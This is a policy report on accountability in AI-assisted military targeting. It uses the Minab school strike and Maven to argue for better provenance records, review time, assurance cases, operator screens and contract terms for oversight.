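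Each of these organisations, which range from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, making 17 in all. When a system passes from its developers to the troops, the developers' senior officer must make sure the receiving organisation has people accountable for it. The receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk.

These officers are responsible for less than their title suggests. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they make sure suitable processes, training and escalation routes exist, but they do not develop, test or certify systems and are not responsible for their use in operations. If the depot record led to a wrong strike, an investigator could ask the Army's senior officer whether the Army had a process for checking old records, but would have to ask someone else why nobody had checked this one. Each of the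 many people involved may be able to show that their own part was in order. Naming one ultimately accountable person should prevent that, though no strike seems to have tested the arrangement in public.

The Pentagon's 2020 principles also make staff responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. In practice, American officials mostly point to the chain of command, as the defence official did in June and Trump did in Memorandum 11. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. According to The New Indian Express, he said AI helped staff process vast amounts of information in the Iran campaign, while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

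An advantage of the American approach is that every strike has a commander, who cannot deflect questions to a long list of other officials. But a field commander has no authority over the intelligence agency that maintains a database or the company that writes the software, and either may have contributed more to an error than the commander who approved the strike.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count.

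The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Public information comes from satellite pictures, a UN investigation and anonymous officials. These sources are not equally reliable.

The pictures are the strongest evidence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

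The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, reported on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

The mission reasoned that the United States is the only party to the war with Tomahawks. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, it also relied on media reports about the American military's preliminary inquiry, so its findings are not fully independent of those reports. Survivors said missiles struck the school twice, and the mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. That conclusion rules out a stray missile, but it does not show that the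 planners knew the building was a school.

The UN mission considered the failure to check the target worse than negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

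The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation, which appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on officials involved in the inquiry, who asked for anonymity. They describe an accumulation of smaller mistakes:

- **The record.** The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
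- **The note.** In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to that database.
- **The timetable.** The administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That shortened the time for finalising targets.
- **The software.** Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.
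- **The missing review.** Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a review was not compulsory but had become routine.

Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders would normally review a target like this. Those who handled this one remained highly confident that it was military, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that summarised the investigation. In the first leaks, in March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

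Some details do not fit together, and only the unpublished report could resolve them. The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school. A picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the pictures were older or nobody recognised what they showed. The UN mission said that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas Bloomberg's sources stress the old classification. Both could be true, but a tip about a commander's movements would have needed different checks from a ten-year-old entry about a building.

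Maven's part is also disputed. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The public accounts do not describe a model mistaking the school for a base. After the strike, Palantir added a Maven function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Software could evidently help with such checks, but this does not show that Palantir had promised to provide them before the strike.

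### What the pace did to review

Officials have not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how long they had. The New Indian Express reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, which left staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. As an illustration, suppose that 20 reviewers work for 12 hours on 1,000 targets:

20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes for each target

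They have that long only if nobody checks anyone else's work. If five specialists have to look at every target, each has less than three minutes per target on average. A single commander approving the whole list in the same 12 hours has about 43 seconds per target.

More reviewers help only if they have different information. Five people who each independently notice half of all errors would together miss about 3 in 100. If all five read the same wrong record and have nothing to compare it with, they may miss every error, which seems to be roughly what happened at Minab.

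A headquarters can also make better use of limited review time. Suppose the 20 reviewers first spend two minutes on each target checking when someone last confirmed its record. That takes about 33 of their 240 working hours. If 100 records are old, the team can spend an hour on each and still have seven minutes for each of the other 900.

Haste is easier to justify in some strikes than in others. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding to an attack without time to plan. If the target is a building that has been there for years, there is usually time to get a new photograph before striking it.

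### What each safeguard would have caught

Testing Maven's models would probably not have prevented the strike, because the wrong label came from a database. Testing the whole decision pipeline, including its operators, would have had a better chance. Testers could have mixed outdated records with good ones, asked staff to review the resulting targets, and found that some staff expected a warning but did not receive one.

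Provenance records would have addressed the central error more directly. A reviewer who saw that nobody had confirmed the site's use for a decade would have had a reason to check it again. But the date would only have raised the question of whether the use had changed. The analyst's note was in another system, so reviewers would have found it only if engineers had linked the two systems or someone had known to search both. Dates also lose their value if most records are old, since staff cannot recheck 1,000 sites in a few days.

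Extra time for approval does little good if confident reviewers do not use it to look for contrary evidence. American forces watched the driver in Kabul for eight hours and still killed him. Slower approval would have allowed time for a new picture of the school, which operated openly, but the record had been wrong for about nine years, and for most of that time nobody was under time pressure.

Limits on use might have worked if they had required a second, independent source, as the Red Cross recommends, or made the civilian-harm review mandatory. Bloomberg notes that it is unclear whether that review would have raised doubts about the site. Banning opaque models from targeting would have helped less, because human planners using the same database could have picked the same building, though they would have needed longer to prepare so many targets.

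Palantir improved Maven within months, but only after the school had been destroyed. People who favour fast fielding can cite the improvement as the kind of learning from use that they predict. However, their main safeguard is that commanders answer for what they approve, and in this case nobody has yet done so in public.

In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation, and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike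 past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon could still call the investigation unfinished.

### Liability, command and contract

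People who ask who is responsible for Minab may have quite different duties in mind.

| Duty | Who may have to answer | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A state's legal liability | The government | Its forces broke international law |
| Criminal command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew of, or had reason to know of, and failed to prevent or punish |
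| Professional responsibility of command | A commander | The unit failed in its task or its standards |
| A supplier's contractual duty | The company | It did not deliver what the contract promised |

A state can be liable even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Where the UN mission describes recklessness, it refers to "the US", not to a particular officer. The mission urged the United States to compensate the victims fully, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

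Enforcing such a duty is difficult. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), relaying Iranian state television, reports that Iran's vice-president for legal affairs says Tehran has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. But states are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts over what their armed forces do in war. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012, even for Nazi war crimes. American law also bars claims against the US government arising from wartime combat.

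Criminal command responsibility requires a crime by subordinates, and honestly relying on a wrong record may not be a crime. The professional duty is much broader, since armies expect commanders to answer for whatever their units do, but their superiors decide the consequences. Officers had approved both the 2015 American air attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the Kabul strike of 2021. The military disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz attack but charged nobody with a crime, and it disciplined nobody over the Kabul strike.

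The supplier's duty depends on the contract. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, and that staff who use such tools often work on assumptions that differ from the contract. A company can therefore fulfil its contract while its customers rely on a check that does not exist.

Britain tries to settle more of this beforehand. JSP 936 requires suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product with the level of confidence its use demands. It recommends that contracts cover ownership of the tests, and access to data and algorithms throughout the product's life. The ministry's senior officers still report "a pressing need for more consistent contract terms", and some parts of the ministry lack the expertise to judge what they are buying.

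### The team that joins the parts

The arguments about Minab mostly concern the officers who approved the target, the agency that kept the record and the company that made the software. They less often concern the integrator, the team or company that connects models, databases and screens into one working system. A platform supplier, a government office or another contractor may do this work. Sometimes several of them each do part of it and nobody is in charge of the whole.

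In the lorry example, the database might store a date for the depot entry, while the connection to the map passes on only the name and coordinates. The officer then cannot see that the entry is eight years old, because the integrator left out the date. The agency that keeps the database can correctly say that the date was there, the map's supplier that its software showed everything it received, and the detector's supplier that its model never used the record.

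The integrator also decides what happens when two databases disagree. The software might show both entries, only the newer one, or only the one from the official database. If someone had connected the 2019 analyst's system to the main database at Minab, that choice would have determined whether reviewers saw the analyst's note and could weigh it.

JSP 936 covers some of this work. It requires teams to deal with differences between test and operational environments, to show that the AI still performs satisfactorily after substantial changes to the host system, and to consider failures that spread between connected systems. But these rules start from the AI component, and the fault at Minab seems to have been mainly in ordinary records and the missing link between them.

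A buyer could close the gap by naming one integrator in the contract and specifying its duties. These might include passing on the date and origin of every record, listing the relevant systems that are not connected, and telling operators in writing which errors the software does not check for. A sentence such as "This system does not check whether site records are out of date" would have taken almost no effort to add. Palantir has former senior military officials at Central Command's headquarters who help keep the software running. A contract could require support staff like these to report when users expect a function that the software lacks.

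The integrator would need some authority in return. A company cannot correct an intelligence agency's database, and it may not even have permission to see the other systems. The government would have to provide access, or appoint an official who can order the agencies to connect their records.

### When approval is enough

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). There is still a serious case for relying on human approval. Commanders have always approved attacks based on work they could not reproduce. A single person with the final say has a strong reason to ask awkward questions, whereas each member of a committee of engineers, lawyers and data managers may assume that someone else has asked them.

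Approval can also work when the reviewer does not understand the model. An officer can demand a recent photograph without knowing how a detector computes a score of 0.91. At Minab, a reviewer with a current picture and half an hour might have stopped the strike.

That argument depends on three conditions. First, the officer needs enough time to make a check that could change the decision. If getting and studying a new picture takes 20 minutes, even a diligent officer cannot do it in a two-minute review. A headquarters could therefore limit the number of targets to what its reviewers have time to check, instead of dividing the available hours among all the targets that leaders want to hit.

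The officer also needs information from outside the recommendation. The reviewers at Minab were reportedly confident, which suggests that a lack of such information was a bigger problem than unwillingness to refuse. The software or the staff should show the officer the case against a target as well as the case for it, including the age of the evidence and any analyst's doubts.

Finally, the officer must be able to refuse in practice. Asking for another day must not damage an officer's career, and a refused target must not simply return to the list under another reviewer's name. Public accounts of Minab do not show whether anyone asked for more time or what would have happened if they had. A headquarters could check whether officers are able to refuse by counting refusals, tracking what happened to the targets and to the officers who refused them, and asking officers in confidence whether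 they had wanted to refuse more often.

If these conditions are missing, the person who gave the approval is still partly accountable, but so are the people who set the terms of the review. An officer with 43 seconds for each target could not have investigated a building in Minab, and the leaders who chose the number of targets and the deadline could have changed both.

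## What a record must contain to be useful to operators

An officer with 43 seconds cannot investigate a building, so somebody else has to do it beforehand and record the findings where the officer will see them. Armed forces already have many formats for recording facts about AI systems, but most are meant for engineers and buyers and describe a model or system in general. An officer judging one building also needs to know when somebody last confirmed what it is used for, which sources disagree and what nobody has checked.

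### Seven documents

| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | Who mainly reads it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data card | Where a data set came from, who labelled it and how it has changed | The people who collected and labelled the data | Developers and testers | What a model learned from the data |
| Model card | A model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses | The model's developers | Testers, integrators and teams that want to reuse the model | How the model behaves inside a larger system |
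| System card | How models, databases, screens and safeguards work together | Supplier and buyer, ideally together | The person who accepts the risk of using the system | Whether today's inputs are right |
| Traceability matrix | Which model version and which test belong to each requirement | Engineers | Testers and auditors | Whether the requirements were sensible |
| Assurance case | Why the system is good enough for a stated use | The project team, with the supplier | The person who accepts the risk | Problems that its authors did not think of |
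| Incident report | What went wrong and the likely cause | Operators, then investigators | Developers and other units | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Log of one recommendation | Inputs, versions, what the screen showed and what people decided | Software, with a reason from the officer | The officer, later reviewers and investigators | Facts missing from every connected source |

Model cards come from civilian practice. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) traces them to a 2018 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. For this study at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities. They found that developers can fill in model cards easily and that readers can compare them. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency,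 keeps its cards in a central store called Bailo, where each card goes through technical and policy reviews.

The main weakness of model cards is that they usually have no separate spaces for claims and evidence. A supplier could write "detects launchers in all terrain" in the same box as results from a desert. Powell and Oswald, citing a 2022 report by Burr and Powell on digital mental healthcare, note that suppliers tend to pitch their product instead of setting out its limits. A model card also leaves out everything around the model, such as a faulty connection that drops the date of a database entry.

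A system card can cover that connection, but companies have not agreed on what one should contain. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was a long, free-form document. Powell and Oswald warn that readers of such a card are easily persuaded by its evidence and struggle to see what is missing. A fixed template helps because an empty box is easy to spot. Their template for national security has sections on mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and requirements that teams revisit over the system's life. The supplier and customer fill it in together if they can. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* notes that completing the template takes expertise from several fields and depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to share what they know.

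In 2026 Britain's Defence AI Centre published an AI Practitioner's Handbook to help teams apply JSP 936. Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that it has templates for short model cards that teams keep up to date, and for system cards meant as a "single source of truth" about system-level risks. The handbook's legal and ethical material was still in development when he wrote. JSP 936 already requires teams to supply every model for real-world use with its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. But the officer will probably never read the warning "unreliable in towns" if it is in the system card and not on the targeting screen. The second part of JSP 936 is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page of the British training tool, so outsiders cannot check how it deals with this.

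The American counterpart is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) built to put the 2020 principles into practice, according to its *RESPONSIBLE AI*. The toolkit includes data and model card templates, and CDAO's *Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* has a table of which roles fill in which fields. In *SHIELD Development/Acquisition*, the toolkit's checklist for developers and buyers, CDAO tells teams to budget for a traceability matrix and for adding lessons to a store of past incidents. CDAO also asks whether the explanation for a system's output automatically appears in the decision report. Operators would benefit most from having that explanation, though it may not reflect what the model computed.

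In July 2026 the office's website still offered a version of the toolkit for generative AI, on CDAO's page *AI RAPID CAPABILITIES CELL*. In November the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new web address. Existing programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, but it is unclear whether the toolkit has moved to the new site. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) reports that six of the ten Pentagon components in the GAO's survey said shared resources and best practices would help them apply the responsible-AI tenets.

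Incident reports should include near misses, in which an officer caught the error in time. These probably far outnumber wrong strikes, and they show other units what to look for. A report also needs a link to the system's log of the recommendation. Without that link, developers can read that "the detector confused a crane with a launcher" but can't find the image or the model version involved.

### How an assurance case fits together

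*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The top claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk. Nobody can test anything so broad, so a team divides it into smaller claims. One of them, for a model that labels vehicles in drone video, might look like this:

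| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In open country by day, at least 80 per cent of "military truck" labels are right |
| Evidence | Testers checked 400 such labels from version 4.2, and 340 were right (85 per cent) |
| Argument | The testers used the same camera, region and season as the planned operation, on flights that the developers had never seen, so the result should hold there |
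| Known gap | The 400 labels include none from towns |

Allowing for chance, a test result of 340 out of 400 means the true rate is probably above 81 per cent, which supports the claim as long as the argument holds. If the army fits a new camera, the test result remains correct, but the team no longer has a good reason to expect the same result in operations. Operators could not learn this from a model card that gave only the test result.

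Because of the gap, the record must also claim that staff will not rely on the labels in towns. Suppose the screen shows a warning there, and 14 of 20 officers notice it in a trial. The risk owner must then decide whether to accept that three in ten officers may miss the warning or have the engineers hide the labels in towns.

Making the argument explicit also helps when several teams each check their own part. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* gives an example in which security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group checks whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. A team that had to support the claim "an enemy cannot cause unsafe movement" would notice that it had no evidence.

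The people who write an assurance case want it to succeed, so someone else should try to find flaws in it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests borrowing from HAZOP, a method engineers use to find hazards by applying a fixed list of guide words to each part of a design. For the truck detector, "late" might lead a reviewer to ask about old records, and "other than" to ask which civilian vehicles look like army trucks. An appendix to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on evidence for the oversight of AI agents, grades each claim on how much depends on it and on how strong its evidence is. A project team that graded its case this way would rate the claim that the trial resembled operation near the top for importance, and perhaps much lower for evidence.

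Reviewers may still disagree about an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on workshop discussions about using such cases as a basis for certifying machinery. Participants found it hard to set objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict on the same case. According to PulseAugur, Cockburn and Farrow met a similar problem when reviewing JSP 936 and named the adequacy of evidence and argument as one of eight areas of difficulty. A ministry could measure the disagreement with little effort by giving the same ten cases to two reviewers who do not confer.

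### A full record for one site

Site 214 is a hypothetical walled yard in a town. An army once repaired vehicles there, and it may now be a bus garage. On the morning of 9 October 2026, software recommends it as a target.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Active military repair yard", 12th on a list of 300 |
| Database entry | "Army vehicle repair yard". An analyst created it in June 2017. Last confirmation: February 2018, from a satellite picture |
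| Patrol report | "Repair yard", 20 September 2026. The patrol copied the description from the database and did not visit |
| Conflicting note | 5 August 2023, in a separate system. An analyst saw a bus company's sign and 14 buses. Nobody has resolved the conflict |
| Drone video | 9 October 2026, 08:40, 50 seconds. Six large vehicles under covers |
| Detection model | Version 4.2. "Military truck" for five of the six vehicles, highest confidence 0.91 |
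| Measured accuracy at that confidence | Open country: 340 of 400 labels right (85 per cent). Towns: 66 of 110 right (60 per cent) |
| Design domain | Open country by day. Site 214 is in a town and so outside the domain |
| Written summary | A language model, version 2.1, used only the database entry and the patrol report |
| Not checked | Recent satellite pictures, the bus company's address, the number of people on site |
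| First decision | Captain A approved the site for the target list at 09:12, after 40 seconds. The screen showed a yellow box, the score of 0.91 and the summary |
| Second decision | Colonel B withdrew that approval at 09:31, after six minutes, and ordered a new picture. The screen showed a short version of this record, and the colonel opened the 2023 note and the video |

The last two rows show why a log needs more than the approver's name. Captain A may have been careless, but nothing on the screen indicated a bus company. If the log contained only "approved, 09:12", an investigator could not tell whether the captain had ignored the note or never seen it.

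A rough calculation shows how much the note matters. Suppose an audit of similar old entries found that 60 per cent still described the site correctly, which makes the odds 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that "truck" labels like these are twice as likely at a repair yard as at a bus garage, and that a note like the analyst's is ten times as likely at a site that has changed use. If the clues are independent, the odds that the yard is still military are:

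1.5 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.3, or a probability of 23 per cent

If an officer never sees the note and mistakes the patrol report for an independent observation that makes a military site five times as likely, the odds become 1.5 × 2 × 5 = 15 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. The factors are invented, and no officer needs to do this calculation. But the difference between 23 and 94 per cent comes entirely from whether the officer has the note and knows where the patrol got its information.

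The list of what was not checked is the hardest part to automate, because software has no record of a source that nobody connected to it. A headquarters could write a standard list of checks for each kind of target and have the software flag every check that has no result.

Records also need standard entries for people's decisions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for civilian workplaces, provides separate entries for approving, rejecting, changing and sending back an AI's output, and lets reviewers record a reason for each change. It also distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from one whose session times out. In a headquarters, that would keep staff from counting a timeout as a review of a target. The protocol also marks whether a system is in trial or real use, so an investigator can tell whether an output could have led to a strike.

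### What fits into 30 seconds

Many adults read about 240 words a minute, or 120 in 30 seconds. The officer also has to look at the picture, so the text should take about half that time. For Site 214, the screen could show this:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Use uncertain. Outside the detector's approved conditions (town) |
| For | Database: army repair yard, last confirmation February 2018. Five "truck" labels, a kind that is right 60% of the time in towns |
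| Against | Bus company's sign and 14 buses, August 2023 |
| Not checked | Recent satellite picture, people on site |
| Next step | New picture, 20 minutes |

The short version leaves out the patrol report because it adds nothing to the database entry. It also leaves out the score of 0.91, which would make the label seem more reliable than it has been in towns. The officer can find both in the full record.

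The lines should be the same for every target, so that nobody can leave out "Against" when it is inconvenient. If staff have found nothing against a target, the line should read "nothing found in three systems" and name the systems, because a blank could also mean that nobody looked. When there are too many facts to include, a simple rule would be to show the newest contrary evidence and the oldest fact on which the recommendation depends. A language model could draft the text, but a person should check it against the sources, because these few lines may be all that the officer reads.

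Thirty seconds is enough time to reject a target or send it back, but not to approve a strike on a building. A commander could therefore let officers refuse after reading only the short version of the record, but require them to open the full record before they approve. Refusing would then be quicker than approving, whereas for Captain A it was slower.

### Two tests of a record

A record is good enough for operators if it helps them catch mistakes. Testers could check this by giving 20 officers 30 recommendations each, six of which contain a planted error. One might have a confirmation date that is eight years old, another might rely on two reports that share one source, and another might give an accuracy figure from an earlier version of the model. Ten officers would use the short record and ten would use the ordinary screen.

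| Invented result | Ordinary screen | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Sound recommendations sent back | 12 of 240 | 24 of 240 |

Here officers with the record catch 24 more errors but make 12 more unnecessary checks. If each check takes 20 minutes, the unnecessary ones add four hours of work, which most commanders would accept for strikes on buildings. The test probably overstates how well both screens work, because officers who meet an error in every fifth case stay alert. In exercises, testers should also plant one error among several hundred sound recommendations. They shouldn't plant errors in live target lists, where a mistake could lead to a real strike.

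An officer may catch an error by luck, so testers should also ask questions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* deals with the people who approve powerful AI models, but its five abilities (reason, predict, challenge, revise and explain) suit a targeting record too. For Site 214, testers could ask:

- Why does the evidence point to a repair yard?
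- What would change if the 2018 satellite picture turned out to show the yard next door?
- What is the best reason to think that the recommendation is wrong?
- Which new fact would change your decision?
- How would you explain the decision to the people who live beside the yard?

Investigators need a different test, such as reconstructing 50 old recommendations picked at random. To keep the test fair, the investigator should have no contact with the staff involved or the supplier, and should get perhaps one working day per case. They should use only the log to establish which inputs and versions the system used, what each officer saw, and who decided what and why. Testers then compare the answers with a screen recording made when the recommendation was issued.

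The investigator should also be able to reproduce the label by running the stored model on the stored inputs. A language model may write a different summary each time, so the log has to keep the original summary and the instructions and settings that produced it. Even if all 50 reconstructions succeed, up to 6 per cent of the remaining records could be unusable, by the same rule as for error-free trials (3 ÷ 50).

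A record that passes one of these tests may still fail the other. An investigator might reconstruct everything from a 200-page log that no officer could use. Five clear lines on a screen might help an officer, but an investigator can't use them if nobody saved them.

### Secrecy, updates and workload

**Trade secrets.** Suppliers may refuse to reveal how they trained a model. Powell and Oswald's interviewees said that concerns about copyright and intellectual property make suppliers less open about their data, and one official called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with third-party AI. But an operator can judge Site 214 without trade secrets, using the age of the database entry, the analyst's note and the detector's accuracy in towns. Auditors need more. The 2022 workshop report on assurance cases describes a modular case, in which a supplier shows what its component achieves but hides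 the inner part. This protects the supplier, but the hidden part might show that the training data had no towns, so at least one independent reviewer should see it under a confidentiality agreement.

**Classification.** A complete record may be too secret for the person who has to use it. The Ministry of Defence requires a model built from classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, and tells teams to consider a higher classification if combining data reveals more. A record that combines a satellite picture, an intercepted call and an informant's report could need a higher classification for the same reason. Keeping them apart is also dangerous, as the analyst's unconnected note at Minab showed. A headquarters could pass on the facts that affect the decision without the source itself, for example "separate human source, June 2026, contradicts military use". The officer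 can't verify such a line, so somebody with access to the source should sign it.

**Model updates.** If a new model arrives every 30 days, last month's card describes the previous model. Software can fill in the version, date and test results automatically, but developers should still write the section on weaknesses themselves. An official told Powell and Oswald that automatic completion relieves people of having to consider what else readers need to know. Until testers have measured the new version's accuracy, the operator's screen should read "accuracy not yet measured", even if the previous version's accuracy was excellent.

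If officers spent four minutes writing up each recommendation, 1,000 recommendations an hour would create about 67 hours of paperwork every hour. Software can record inputs, versions and screens automatically, so officers would need to write only a short reason when they refuse a target or approve a strike. Reading the records also takes time, whatever their format. At 30 seconds each, the same 1,000 recommendations would keep more than eight people busy without a break, and reading the full records would take far longer.

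An academic told Powell and Oswald that assurance can easily become a rubber-stamping exercise and create a false sense of security. Longer forms would probably make this worse. Planting errors is a better remedy, because a reviewer who signs everything will miss them. Supervisors can also look for sentences repeated across hundreds of records, such as "no conflicting information", and check a few of those records against the sources. Whittaker describes the British handbook's approach to assurance as a repeated cycle, which should help if someone checks whether the later rounds ever change anything.

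### Contract terms

An army may lose its records if the supplier controls them. The directive JSP 936 requires British teams to monitor AI in use and keep assuring models that change, but CSIS finds that these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms. In its checklist, the American CDAO asks buyers to settle documentation, usage rights, data access and audit access before they sign, and to avoid formats that tie them to one supplier. Buyers and suppliers should also agree on who is responsible if something goes wrong.

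Those points could become terms like these:

| Contract term | What it secures |
|---|---|
| The government owns all logs and can export them in an open format | Investigators can read them after the contract ends |
| The supplier keeps every version used in operations, with its settings, for ten years | Investigators can run the same model again |
| Independent auditors may inspect training data and test results in confidence | Trade secrets do not prevent an inquiry |
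| Each update comes with a new model card and test results before anyone switches to it | Officers do not see accuracy figures for an old version |
| The supplier reports a serious fault within 24 hours | Commanders can stop using the affected part |
| Subcontractors accept the same duties | A missing link in the supply chain does not hide the cause of an error |
| The last payment depends on a successful reconstruction of 50 sample recommendations | The supplier has a reason to make the logs work |

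The requirement to keep old versions matters most for language models that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier can retire such a model at any time, and nobody could then reproduce the summary of Site 214.

The Pentagon can write documentation requirements into contracts, as its recent templates for buying language models show. The templates, issued on 20 October 2026, include a form for choosing what suppliers must disclose, standard wording for tenders and standard contract clauses, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Suppliers may have to provide model or system documentation and a way to report bad outputs. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers have 15 business days to answer a written notice of a possible violation, and that the department can treat the requirements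 as material terms of the contract.

However, the templates serve the administration's policy against ideological bias and do not provide for logs of individual recommendations. The White House budget office memo behind them does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Fifteen business days would also be much too slow for a fault in a targeting system, because the fault could affect thousands of recommendations in that time.

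Strict terms could shut out small companies, a risk that Powell and Oswald's interviewees raised about assurance in general. JSP 936 allows for this by making its requirements proportionate to the maturity and nature of the application. Software that recommends buildings as targets needs ten years of stored versions, which would be unnecessary for a tool that drafts leave schedules.

A headquarters can improve its records before any contract changes. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, offers five draft procedures for units that use algorithms in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. A commander could begin with a one-page order requiring staff to record when somebody last confirmed each site's use and to save an image of the screen on which they approved the site as a target.
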